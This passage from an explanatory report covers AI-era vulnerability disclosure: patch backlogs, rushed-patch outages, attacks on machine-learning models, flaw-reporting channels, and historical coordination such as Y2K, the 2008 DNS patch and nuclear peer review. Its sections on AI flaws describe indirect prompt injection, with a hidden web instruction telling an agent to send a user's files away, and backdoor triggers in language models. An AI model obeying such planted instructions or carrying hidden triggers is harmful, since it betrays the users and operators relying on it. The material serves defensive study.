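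This assumes that every report describes a real flaw. If only 120 of the 200 do, maintainers who can fix 120 a week will keep up, provided that dismissing the other 80 takes no time. But suppose a fix takes four hours and a dismissal takes one. The maintainers have 480 hours a week, enough for 120 fixes. Dismissing 80 false reports takes 80 of those hours and leaves time for only 100 fixes, so the backlog of real flaws grows by 20 a week, as it did before AI.

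Better reports would therefore help as much as more maintainers. Anthropic says it includes a patch or workaround with its reports where it can, and agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending them large numbers of reports. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Since October, curl has required low- and medium-severity reports to be filed publicly because it was receiving so many. CIS says excess reports have forced some bug-reporting programmes to close.

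### Fixing the dangerous flaws first

A growing backlog is less alarming if attackers never exploit most of it. VulnCheck knew of attacks on 1,363 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers published in 2026, or about 1.4 percent, according to The Straits Times. VulnCheck's count is separate from CISA's list and leaves out attacks that nobody has detected.

Suppose five of the 200 weekly reports are dangerous. If maintainers pick 120 to fix without regard to danger, an average of two dangerous flaws go unfixed each week, or 104 a year. If they can recognise the dangerous ones and fix them first, none go unfixed, although the total backlog still grows by 4,160 a year.

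They don't need to recognise every dangerous flaw. If they spot four of the five, they have time for 116 of the other 196, so the fifth has about a 59 percent chance of being fixed. They would leave about 21 dangerous flaws unfixed a year. Before AI, with 100 reports and 80 fixes a week and the same share of dangerous flaws, they would have left 26. The risk can therefore fall while the total backlog grows four times as fast, as long as dangerous flaws take no longer to fix than others.

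It is hard to tell which flaws are the most serious. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. A label that applies to nine out of ten flaws doesn't help much in choosing among them. CISA's list is more selective, but it includes only flaws that attackers have already exploited. Part of the job of a clearinghouse such as the US government's Gold Eagle is to rank reports before attackers exploit the flaws.

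### Will the flaws run out?

Defenders have one long-term advantage. Once everyone has installed a good patch, the flaw is gone, and attackers have to find another. If a program contains a fixed number of flaws, defenders can eventually remove nearly all of them.

Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws, and an attacker's search would turn up ten of them at random. If defenders have already fixed 900, the attacker has a 65 percent chance of finding at least one open flaw (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If they have fixed 990, the chance is about 10 percent. Most of the benefit comes from fixing the last 100 flaws, which helps explain why finding hundreds of flaws may make little difference at first. If the program had 100,000 flaws, fixing 900 would barely reduce the attacker's chance of success.

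New code can add vulnerabilities while maintainers fix old ones. If maintainers fix 120 flaws a week and programmers add 50, the total falls by 70 a week, but if programmers add 130, it grows by 10. AI could raise or lower the number of flaws added. Anthropic expects developers to use models like Mythos to catch flaws before they release their software, but developers also use AI to write much more code.

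Researchers can estimate how many flaws remain by checking how often separate searches find the same ones. If two independent searches each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, the second search found half of the flaws that the first one found. This suggests that it also found about half of all the flaws, for a total of about 200. If only two are the same, the estimated total is 5,000.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that different searchers are finding the same flaws more often, and gives this as a reason for changing the company's disclosure rules. This is the best evidence that the stock of flaws is finite in practice, but Anthropic gives no rate from which to estimate its size. Similar models may also share blind spots, which would make the stock seem smaller than it is. VulnCheck treats the 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger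 as flaws that somebody else found first. But Anthropic uses "duplicate" there for a second record of one of its own findings, so they are not evidence of rediscovery by others.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks early in 2026. Mythos, a newer model, then found more than ten times as many. This is a reason for caution about assuming that few flaws remain when a search slows down, because the slowdown can come from the limits of the model, and the next model may find more.

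Benchmarks do not settle the question either, because a test with known answers can contain only flaws that somebody has already found. The best models now find over 85 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, up from under 20 percent at the start of 2025, according to Anthropic. If they found the same share of the unknown flaws in real software, the supply would soon run low, but the CyberGym score does not show whether they would.

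A program that rarely changes probably has a finite number of vulnerabilities, but there is not yet good evidence that defenders are close to exhausting them in any major piece of software.

### When finding a flaw makes things worse

Some of the flaws that defenders find would otherwise have stayed hidden, and publishing a patch shows attackers where to look. Google has found attackers using language models to work backwards from security patches to the flaws they repair, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

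Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a program with a hidden flaw, and attackers have a 5 percent chance of finding it and breaking into all of them. If defenders leave the flaw alone, the expected number of breaches is 50. If they publish a patch instead, attackers may have a 20 percent chance of building an exploit from it while 300 hospitals are still unpatched. The expected number of breaches is then 60, so finding the flaw has made things slightly worse.

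Two changes would reverse that result. If only 100 hospitals are still unpatched when the exploit arrives, the expected number of breaches falls to 20. If attackers have AI tools of their own and a 20 percent chance of finding the hidden flaw, leaving it alone leads to an expected 200 breaches, and publishing the patch is much better even if hospitals are slow to install it. The case for looking for flaws therefore depends on how likely attackers are to find the same ones and how quickly people install patches. Anthropic's report of more frequent rediscovery strengthens that case.

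So far, attackers have made little use of the vulnerabilities Anthropic found. VulnCheck knows of attacks on two of the 442 CVE entries it credits to the company, compared with about six expected at the general rate for 2026. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws were not very useful to attackers, but the count would be just as low if disclosure had worked and maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers knew about them.

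Rediscovery also makes it less safe to keep flaws secret. From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a high- or critical-severity flaw, and 45 days for others. It will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the deadline remains seven days. A shorter deadline reduces the time attackers might have to find a flaw while it is secret, but it does not increase the hours volunteers can spend on fixes each week. If they miss the deadline, Anthropic publishes the flaw without a patch, and attackers can use it.

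### The cost of haste

In November 2026, a run of outages made the risks of hurried repairs a public issue. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on 11 November. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had transaction delays on 16 November. On 17 November, Apple lost some services, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network for classified communication.

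The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack, Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported. Attackers did breach an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident. Cybersecurity experts and US officials told Reuters that rushed patching was probably a major factor, although the causes were still unclear. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security said emergency patches were going into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

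The evidence for that explanation is strongest for the NSA, whose outage is the only one with a public explanation that points directly to security patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that after an October alert about flaws in PHP, a language that runs websites around the world, some systems did "not come back up" as expected from patching. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. It did not say what the fix was for, so the fix may have had nothing to do with security. Microsoft also said AI had not caused the outage. Apple blamed an internal update, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug.

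Even so, more patches will mean more accidents unless the patches get better. If each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something, the chance of a failure is about 6 percent in a month with 60 changes and about 70 percent in a month with 1,200. Using AI to write the patches may not help much yet. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them.

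A hospital has to weigh the risk that a patch will fail against the risk of a breach while it tests the patch. Suppose a week of testing cuts the chance of failure from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, and a failure would cost $200,000. Testing then saves an expected $3,000. If a breach would cost $2 million and the chance of one during that week is 0.1 percent, waiting costs an expected $2,000, so the hospital should test. If attackers are already using the flaw and the chance is 1 percent, waiting costs an expected $20,000, so the hospital should install the patch at once. The break-even point is a 0.15 percent chance of a breach. A hospital with two technicians cannot estimate a chance that small for every patch, so it depends on others to tell it which flaws attackers are using.

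## Can flaws in AI models be reported and fixed like software flaws?

Researchers can report flaws in AI models much as they report software flaws, but developers can rarely fix them in the same way. A software company can usually find the faulty lines of code and replace them. A trained model's behaviour comes from its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the answers are good enough. A large model can have hundreds of billions of them, and no single one holds the flaw, so developers can't fix it by replacing one faulty part. They can make particular attacks less likely to work, and have made real progress since 2025, but nobody has a general fix.

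### Four kinds of attack

An attacker can mislead a model by carefully altering its input. Lohn started with a photograph of Healy Hall, a Georgetown University building, which a common image recognition system labelled a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After Lohn made changes that people would find hard to notice, the system labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. A developer could retrain the system on altered pictures, but retraining costs more than finding a new attack, and a defence against one kind of small change may fail against another. The altered picture would probably fool other image systems too, although making them all label it a triceratops would be harder.

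Attackers can also poison the data a model learns from. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) describes researchers who made tiny changes to pictures of frogs and left every label correct. A model trained on those pictures then mistook planes for frogs. To repair such a model, a developer has to find the poisoned examples, remove them and train again, while the attacker may have needed to change only a few pictures. The gap in effort between developer and attacker is smaller here than for misleading inputs, because attackers often have to train their own model to check that the poison works.

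In a data extraction attack, an attacker gets a model to leak information. Suppose a company trains a diagnostic model on patients' records. Models are often more confident about cases from their training data, so an unusually confident answer about John Doe suggests that his record was in the data. The attacker may need only a few hundred or a few thousand questions. Deleting the record afterwards doesn't help, because the model has already learned from it. The company could retrain with differential privacy, a technique that limits what anyone can learn about one person, but this usually makes the model less accurate. Other extraction attacks copy the model, and attackers can use the copy to practice attacks on every product that contains the original.

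Hidden instructions, or indirect prompt injections, have become more important as AI agents have begun to act on people's behalf. For example, a web page that someone asks an agent to summarise might contain hidden text telling it to send that person's files to a stranger. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that the methods programmers use to separate data from commands in ordinary software generally do not work for AI. Attackers can write new hidden instructions with almost no effort, and Anthropic warns that any page, document or advertisement an agent loads could contain them, so blocking suspicious pages is not enough either.

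One set of malicious instructions can work on many companies' products. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 of the most capable models of the time. About 3 percent of the attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least occasionally, and some strategies worked on several families of models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

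### Shared data and models

Most developers reuse public datasets such as ImageNet, which has more than 14 million labelled pictures, or download a pretrained model and adapt it. Lohn notes that Google cut its translation code from 500,000 lines to 500 by building on shared resources of this kind. Reuse saves money but gives many products a common point of failure.

A poisoned pretrained model is especially hard to detect. In one experiment, researchers built triggers into a language model so that unusual letter combinations such as "cf" controlled whether it classified a review as positive or negative. The triggers could survive retraining on new data. A company that downloaded the model might never see the original data, and its tests would miss the problem unless they happened to include a trigger.

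Some weaknesses in AI products are ordinary software flaws. TensorFlow, a popular library for building models, listed 34 vulnerabilities in 2020. Programmers can patch these, and the CVE programme can give each one an ID number. Flaws are harder to report and fix when the code works as intended but the trained model is still easy to fool.

### What if model flaws had CVE numbers?

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) tests the existing system with a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. The team, at Carnegie Mellon, the home of CERT/CC, took two cases through the six stages of vulnerability management. The first was gradient descent, a standard method for training neural networks, which produces classifiers that attackers can fool. The second was a pair of trained models for detecting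 people, which researchers had defeated with a pattern on a T-shirt.

The discovery of flaws would change least. Academics had already published more than 1,900 papers on such attacks since 2014, and they would become vulnerability researchers. It is hard to say how many flaws they have found, because CVE rules give separate numbers to flaws that engineers can fix independently, and nobody knew how to fix these. Gradient descent would get a single CVE number covering every system that depends on it, and every released model would also have at least one open number of its own.

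Analysts rank reported flaws by severity at intake. The usual scoring system considers a reasonable worst case. Developers can use gradient descent to train almost anything, including a system that steers a car, so the flaw scores 10 out of 10. Most flaws in trained models would probably score above 9 for the same reason, and a hospital with two technicians could not use such similar scores to decide what to do first.

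The analysis stage should identify the cause of a flaw and the products it affects. The causes of flaws in AI models were still a research question in 2020, and companies rarely disclose which algorithm or model a product uses. This also makes coordination harder, because a coordinator has to know whom to notify. A general method such as gradient descent has no owner to contact. A trained model does have a maker, but there is no list of the companies that have built it into their products. Researchers might also become less willing to share models if they saw a CVE number as a criticism of their work.

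Disclosure would bring two professions into conflict. Security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, whereas machine learning researchers tend to publish attacks without warning anyone.

The process fails most badly at the last stage, response. Security teams use scanners to check a program's version, but a scanner can't tell which algorithm trained a model. Even if a team finds the flaw, it has no patch to install and can only change the conditions in which the model is used. Against the T-shirt, a site could require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed one. A warning can include such specific advice only if it concerns a particular model, which is a good argument for numbering flaws in models instead of flaws in algorithms.

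Spring and colleagues did not recommend for or against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in AI models. The flaw in gradient descent seemed to qualify for one under the CVE rules. Several CERT/CC analysts preferred to call it a general category of weakness, partly because many organisations require their staff to fix every numbered flaw promptly. A hospital with such a policy would be breaking its own rules indefinitely because it could not fix this flaw.

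But the process can work. Apple received a CVE number for a flaw in Face ID, its facial recognition system, and fixed the flaw by improving the models. Apple owned the models, knew which products contained them and could send out an update. Many of the problems in the thought experiment come from not having an owner like that.

### The 2022 workshop and coordinated flaw disclosure

In July 2022, security specialists, AI researchers, lawyers and officials met at a workshop organised by Georgetown and Stanford researchers. Musser and colleagues report that participants saw differences between flaws in AI models and flaws in other software. Retraining a model to fix a flaw may be too expensive, make the model worse at its normal work, or introduce new flaws. It can also be unclear what counts as an attack, since a person who confuses a facial recognition system may only be wearing sunglasses.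 The participants still did not think these differences justified a separate system for AI flaws, and wanted security teams to extend the existing one.

Most of the participants' recommendations concerned institutions. Companies should consider security throughout a model's life and have a trusted forum for telling one another about attacks. People should generally know when a high-risk AI system, such as one that affects access to housing or healthcare, is making decisions about them. Government agencies should explain how their existing security rules apply to AI. Participants thought Congress did not yet need to change the anti-hacking laws, but they wanted governments to fund security research and provide places to test models.

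Participants disagreed about how long to keep a flaw secret when it has no patch. One argued for longer secrecy because publication would help attackers. Another argued that secrecy is meant to allow time for a patch, so without one there is little reason to keep users from protecting themselves. The second argument seems stronger for flaws that will last for years. If attackers have a 5 percent chance of finding a flaw each year, they have about a 23 percent chance of finding it within five years, and users who don't know about it cannot add safeguards in the meantime.

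*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a more detailed procedure. It defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, which the developer would set out in a public document called a model card. For example, a spam filter is expected to miss an occasional email, but a reliable way to get any email past it would be worth reporting.

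The person reporting the flaw would submit sample inputs and the model's outputs. If the developer rejected the report, an independent panel could hear an appeal and examine confidential data that the developer did not want to show the reporter. Once the developer or the panel had accepted a flaw, an automated test would check later versions of the model for it, because a flaw that disappears from one version can return in the next.

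The weak point is that developers write their own model cards, so a developer can put hidden instructions out of scope by stating that its model has no protection against them. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which would bring a widespread use into scope even if the developer had not planned for it. Somebody would still have to decide how widespread a use must be to qualify. The panel could decide whether a flaw exists but could not fix it.

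### Reporting channels in 2026

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied 264 AI companies and found that 36 percent had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that supply the underlying models, only 8 percent lacked a reporting channel.

Piao and colleagues also tallied which AI flaws the policies accept reports about. Two of the categories, jailbreaking and hallucination, concern a model's output. Jailbreaking means bypassing a model's safety rules, and a hallucination is a false statement presented as fact.

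| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Poisoned training data | 6 | 1 |
| Misleading inputs | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but companies tend to welcome reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security breaches or threaten their own property, and they often exclude flaws they do not expect to fix. Google, for example, says in its policy that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Excluding such flaws is reasonable for a programme that pays for each report, since the company could otherwise keep paying indefinitely for examples of the same problem. But most public AI incidents concern unsafe content, for which reporting channels are weakest.

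Existing reporting channels are poorly connected. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. It found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect the competitors' models too. A researcher who finds an attack that works on five companies' models may therefore have to fill in five forms, and any company the researcher doesn't report to may never learn of the attack.

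Longpre and colleagues consider AI flaw reporting "decades behind" its software equivalent. They built FLARE-AI, a system that can send one report to many developers, coordinators and databases. A report has only six required fields. Several organisations have agreed to connect to the system, but its designers have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

Several shared databases already exist. The AI Incident Database collects accounts of harm, AVID catalogues flaws, and ATLAS, from the research organisation MITRE, describes methods of attack. They use different categories, so combining their records is difficult. The standards bodies ETSI and ISO are working on common rules for reporting.

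Coordination on hidden instructions has gone further. Gray Swan, a security company, runs a recurring public competition with the British and US government AI institutes and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It held six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection. After the competition that He and Zharmagambetov describe, each developer received the attacks on its own models, and the two institutes received the full dataset. This division is sensible because the institutes can look for weaknesses across the industry without showing every company how to attack its rivals' models.

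### How well do models resist hidden instructions?

The newer models are much harder to fool. On a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5 percent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent against its successor, Opus 5, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. No attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but that doesn't rule out a low success rate. If attacks worked in 2 percent of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about 7 percent of the time.

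Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that when an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without added safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6 percent without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. One overall score for a model would hide these differences.

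Attackers succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. On another Gray Swan test, they succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten, and 63 percent with 100, The Decoder reported. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99 percent of the time, so the model was probably much harder to attack in some situations than in others. Both developers and attackers can use that information to find the weak situations.

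Even a very low attack success rate can matter for a widely used model. If a hidden instruction on a web page works on one visit in 1,000, and 10,000 agents visit the page each day, it will take control of about ten agents a day. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully prevent such attacks.

Unlike the maker of the hospital's pump software, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can protect every customer at once by retraining the model or adding a filter, without waiting for two technicians to install anything. Developers may therefore close the exposure window for a particular attack quickly, even if they cannot close it for the whole class of attacks. People who run their own copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, have to replace those copies themselves.

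### Protecting the whole system

Lohn instead proposes assuming that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and designing the rest of the system to limit the damage. In the standard example, a self-driving car misreads a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign because of a sticker. The car also has lasers that detect crossing traffic, and it may have information that junctions like this one usually have stop signs. Its sensors may also show other cars stopping, or a human driver may intervene.

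Suppose the sticker fools the camera 90 percent of the time, the car's map is missing 2 percent of stop signs, and the lasers miss crossing traffic 1 percent of the time. If these failures are independent, all three happen together about once in 5,600 approaches. The camera is as easy to fool as before, but the car is far safer. The drawbacks are extra equipment and more unnecessary stops, since any of the three can now stop the car by mistake.

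The calculation fails if the safeguards share a weakness. If one model combines the camera, map and laser data, and an attacker can fool that model 5 percent of the time, the risk of failure is at least 5 percent, however good the sensors are.

The same approach works for hidden instructions. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to read referral letters and suggest settings for infusion pumps. Instructions hidden in a letter might cause the agent to suggest a dangerous dose. The hospital can prevent the agent from changing the pumps directly, set a fixed maximum dose on each pump, and have a nurse approve every change. But if the nurse approves suggestions out of habit, the hospital loses a safeguard it is counting on.

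These outer defences also reduce the need for the model itself to withstand every attack. CSET, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that making a model harder to deceive often makes it less accurate. An antivirus model that ignores patterns attackers can fake may also miss new malware. Combining the model with tools that do not use machine learning can be better than hardening it further.

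### What coordination can do without a complete fix

Shared warnings are useful if the recipient can act on them. If a hospital learns that a named model obeys instructions hidden in referral letters, it can withdraw the access to its pumps from any agent that uses the model that same afternoon. A general warning that image models can make mistakes gives technicians nothing to act on, and they will soon lose interest. To warn the right hospitals, a coordinator needs to know which products contain the model. Lohn recommends that important projects keep inventories of their data, models and libraries, and suggests a government repository of trusted versions. Each file would have a digital fingerprint so that users could check that nobody had altered it. The fingerprint would not show whether the original had been poisoned, so somebody would have to test each model before adding it to the repository.

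Limits on use can take effect before researchers understand a flaw. Developers can vary these limits for different users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards against certain high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Regulators and large buyers can also set limits, for example by requiring that no AI agent can change a drug dose without approval. Such rules make the agent less useful, so they make most sense where a mistake could kill someone.

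Redundancy also needs coordination when organisations rely on one another as backups. Two neighbouring hospitals might each plan to send patients to the other if its AI system fails. If both systems use the same model, one attack could disable both, and the hospitals might not know this in advance. A health agency with an inventory of the models in use could warn them and ask one to keep a backup that does not depend on AI.

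Of these measures, only research funding might eventually make the others less necessary. By some counts, work on attacking and defending models made up less than 1 percent of academic AI research when Musser and colleagues wrote, and much of it assumed unrealistic attackers who could change individual pixels. Companies will pay to protect their own products, as the improvement in Claude's test results shows, but cleaning a public dataset or checking a free model for poison invites the same free riding as reviewing shared code. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, has funded TrojAI, a competition to detect poisoned models, with NIST running the tests. In 2021 it covered only the simplest image models, and Lohn wanted other agencies to copy and expand it.

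## Which past efforts across sectors succeeded, and why?

Four earlier efforts brought rival companies and government agencies together to reduce a shared technical danger, and in each case the danger shrank. Programmers repaired date-handling software before the year 2000. Software makers jointly patched the internet's naming system in 2008. US nuclear operators have inspected one another since shortly after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and US airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators have run a joint safety programme since the late 1990s. Critics say some of this work was unnecessary or that the organisers took too much credit, and they are partly right about the year 2000 repairs. The nuclear and aviation programmes are the better models for AI risk because they manage dangers that have no permanent fix.

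### Repairing dates before the year 2000

In the 1960s programmers saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits. A computer that read "00" as 1900 would miscalculate ages, interest and expiry dates. In 1999, for example, a medicine due to expire in 2001 would appear to be 98 years out of date. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) explains that this error, known as Y2K, could make many unrelated systems fail at the same time, unlike most software errors.

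Anyone could test for the year 2000 problem by moving a clock forward. When Chrysler set the clocks at one of its factories to 31 December 1999, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. A Swedish nuclear plant ran the same test in 1998, and the reactor shut down because its computers did not recognise the date.

In February 1998 President Clinton created a council to coordinate the American response to the Y2K bug and put John Koskinen, a former budget official, in charge. The council set up more than 20 working groups, one for each sector, in which a federal agency worked with trade associations. For example, the Department of Energy worked with the electricity industry's reliability council. The United Nations brought together officials from about 120 countries that December, and a small international centre with World Bank funding began sharing advice two months later.

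The council could not order most companies to do anything. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that there was too little time for new federal regulation, except in industries such as finance that already had strong regulators. Congress instead protected companies that shared information about Y2K. A 1998 law limited their liability for statements made in good faith and eased competitors' antitrust worries, and a 1999 law discouraged frivolous lawsuits.

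Private pressure accounted for much of the remaining progress. By 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that they could not approve a company's accounts without assurances about its essential systems. Visa prepared monthly fines for banks whose terminals rejected cards that expired in 2000.

The United States spent about $100 billion on the Year 2000 computer problem, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. The first federal estimate was only $2.3 billion, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, testimony from GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress. Estimates of worldwide spending range from $200 billion to $500 billion.

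Hundreds of faults appeared in January 2000. None caused a serious national disruption, but some did harm. Thomas describes a laboratory system, used in nine British hospitals, that began to miscalculate women's ages. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. The Pentagon lost its satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a faulty repair.

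### Did countries that spent little do just as well?

The economist John Quiggin, who had doubted the scale of the danger before 2000, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most Y2K spending was wasted. He thinks organisations should have fixed only their most critical systems in advance and repaired the rest after they failed. His main evidence is Italy, where the official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999 and which some advisers told travellers to avoid that New Year. Italy had no more trouble than Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion.

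The raw totals exaggerate the difference between countries, because larger and more computerised countries had more to repair. Nobody had counted each country's computer systems, so the international centre used the number of telephone lines as a rough substitute. Thomas reproduces its figures for three countries.

| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
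| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

The United States spent about 14 times as much as Italy in total but only twice as much per line, so Italy did much more than its reputation suggests. The adjustment does not refute Quiggin's argument, though, because the full index of 50 countries ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, and Bulgaria had no national breakdown either.

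The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) gives two explanations for the rest of the gap. Countries that relied less on computers had less to lose, and countries that started late paid lower prices. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, but automated tools later cut that to a few cents. A bank with ten million lines would have paid about $15 million at the 1996 price and $500,000 at five cents a line.

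Late starters also learned what they could ignore. People had worried about lifts until a year of testing showed they were fine. In late 1998 experts expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into machines to fail, but by the end of 1999 the estimate was 0.001 percent. Somebody had to pay for those tests and tools first, though, and Italy would have had less to copy if every country had waited as it did.

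Large organisations could not have waited in any case. Koskinen said in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that federal agencies began coordinated work in 1995 and were still working as fast as they could in mid-1999. Los Angeles County estimated that about 60 percent of its systems would have stopped without repairs.

Quiggin also argues from the timing of failures. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35 percent of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, as computers began to process dates in the following year, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system failed in 1999, he argues, the best forecast for 2000 was also zero. But the absence of failures in 1999 is weak evidence. If three critical failures had been expected that year, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of seeing none, and the same ratio would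 have meant five or six in 2000. Systems that process future dates, such as accounting systems, also differ from those that use only the current date, so the record of the first group in 1999 may not predict how the second would perform in 2000.

All these witnesses had a stake in the answer. Thomas had led Y2K consulting at Deloitte, Koskinen was defending his own programme, and Quiggin had published his doubts in 1999. The evidence best supports the view that banks, payrolls and government benefits needed the early repairs, but that much of the checking of small businesses and ordinary machines was unnecessary. Quiggin largely accepts the need for early repairs to the few systems that had to run continuously. Nobody could know that ordinary machines didn't need so much checking until many of them had been checked.

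Quiggin convincingly explains why organisations overspent. Managers could expect a lawsuit if they skipped the repairs and something failed, but nobody sued a company for repairing too much. This legal risk pushed slow organisations to start repairs, but it also made it hard for any organisation to stop.

### The joint patch of 2008

The Domain Name System, or DNS, turns a web address into the number that computers use to find a site. An internet provider's server looks up the number and stores it for all its customers. If an attacker can get a false answer to the server before the real one arrives, customers who type their bank's address may reach a fake site instead.

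The false answer must carry the same identification number as the server's query, which can be any of 65,536 values. Attackers used to get few guesses, because a server that had stored the real answer would not look it up again for some time. Early in 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way around the wait. An attacker could send the server an endless series of made-up names in the bank's domain, guess the identification number for each one, and put the false address in an extra part of the reply.

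The patch made the server also choose one of about 16,000 ports, or channels, at random for each question, so an attacker had to guess both numbers. Suppose an attacker sends 100 false answers for each of 1,000 made-up names. The chance of at least one success is about 78 percent before the patch and about 0.01 percent after it. The flaw is still there, but exploiting it takes roughly 16,000 times as many guesses.

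Kaminsky and Paul Vixie, a veteran DNS engineer, arranged a secret meeting at Microsoft's campus in March. The meeting included people from the US government and engineers from companies such as Cisco, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*. CERT/CC then contacted about 150 suppliers, at first asking only who made DNS software and giving no details. On 8 July the main suppliers released their patches together, and Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw a month later.

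The participants relied on trust and a publication date. No regulator ordered the effort, and no special law protected them. It mostly took engineers' time, at the suppliers and at every organisation that ran a server, and nobody seems to have added up the total.

Faber (2008), in *Responsible Disclosure*, measured the result by watching internet traffic from a group of home users and a group of servers.

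| Date in 2008 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 March | Engineers meet at Microsoft |
| 8 July | Suppliers release patches; 62 percent of the servers are vulnerable |
| 21 July | Details of the flaw leak |
| 23 July | Working attack code is public |
| 30 July | Faber's first confirmed attacks |
| Early August | Patching levels off with 25 percent of the servers still vulnerable |

About 150 suppliers kept the DNS vulnerability secret for 14 weeks, which is impressive given how easily embargoes leak, but the secret lasted only 13 days after the patch was released. Schneier, in *The DNS Vulnerability*, thought a leak was inevitable because too many people knew. At the patching rate Faber recorded, about a third of the servers were still vulnerable when the attacks began. The suppliers had coordinated well, but thousands of separate administrators had to install the patch, and a quarter of the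 servers were still unpatched after the month the organisers had allowed.

The large suppliers could have adopted stronger protection years earlier, without any secret meeting. Guessing the identification number was an old idea, and a slide deck by the Internet Systems Consortium (2008), which makes the most widely used DNS software, lists three rival programs that were not immediately vulnerable. But once the large suppliers had failed to act, releasing the patches simultaneously was clearly better than letting one company's patch expose the others' customers.

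The organisers were also lucky. Securosis' *Dan Kaminsky Discovers Fundamental Issue In DNS* (2008) noted on the day of the release that this patch, unusually, did not immediately reveal the flaw it repaired. Attackers now use language models to work backwards from patches, so a team that repeated the plan today could not count on the flaw staying secret for 13 days.

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

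In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, which led the operators to misjudge how much water was in the reactor. Much the same thing had happened at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, without serious damage, but the lesson had not reached Pennsylvania.

The industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* describes the institute as a "private regulatory bureaucracy" funded by the plants' owners. Its first head was an admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an outstanding safety record. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends about two weeks watching a plant operate. The institute then grades the plant and tells the owner what to improve.

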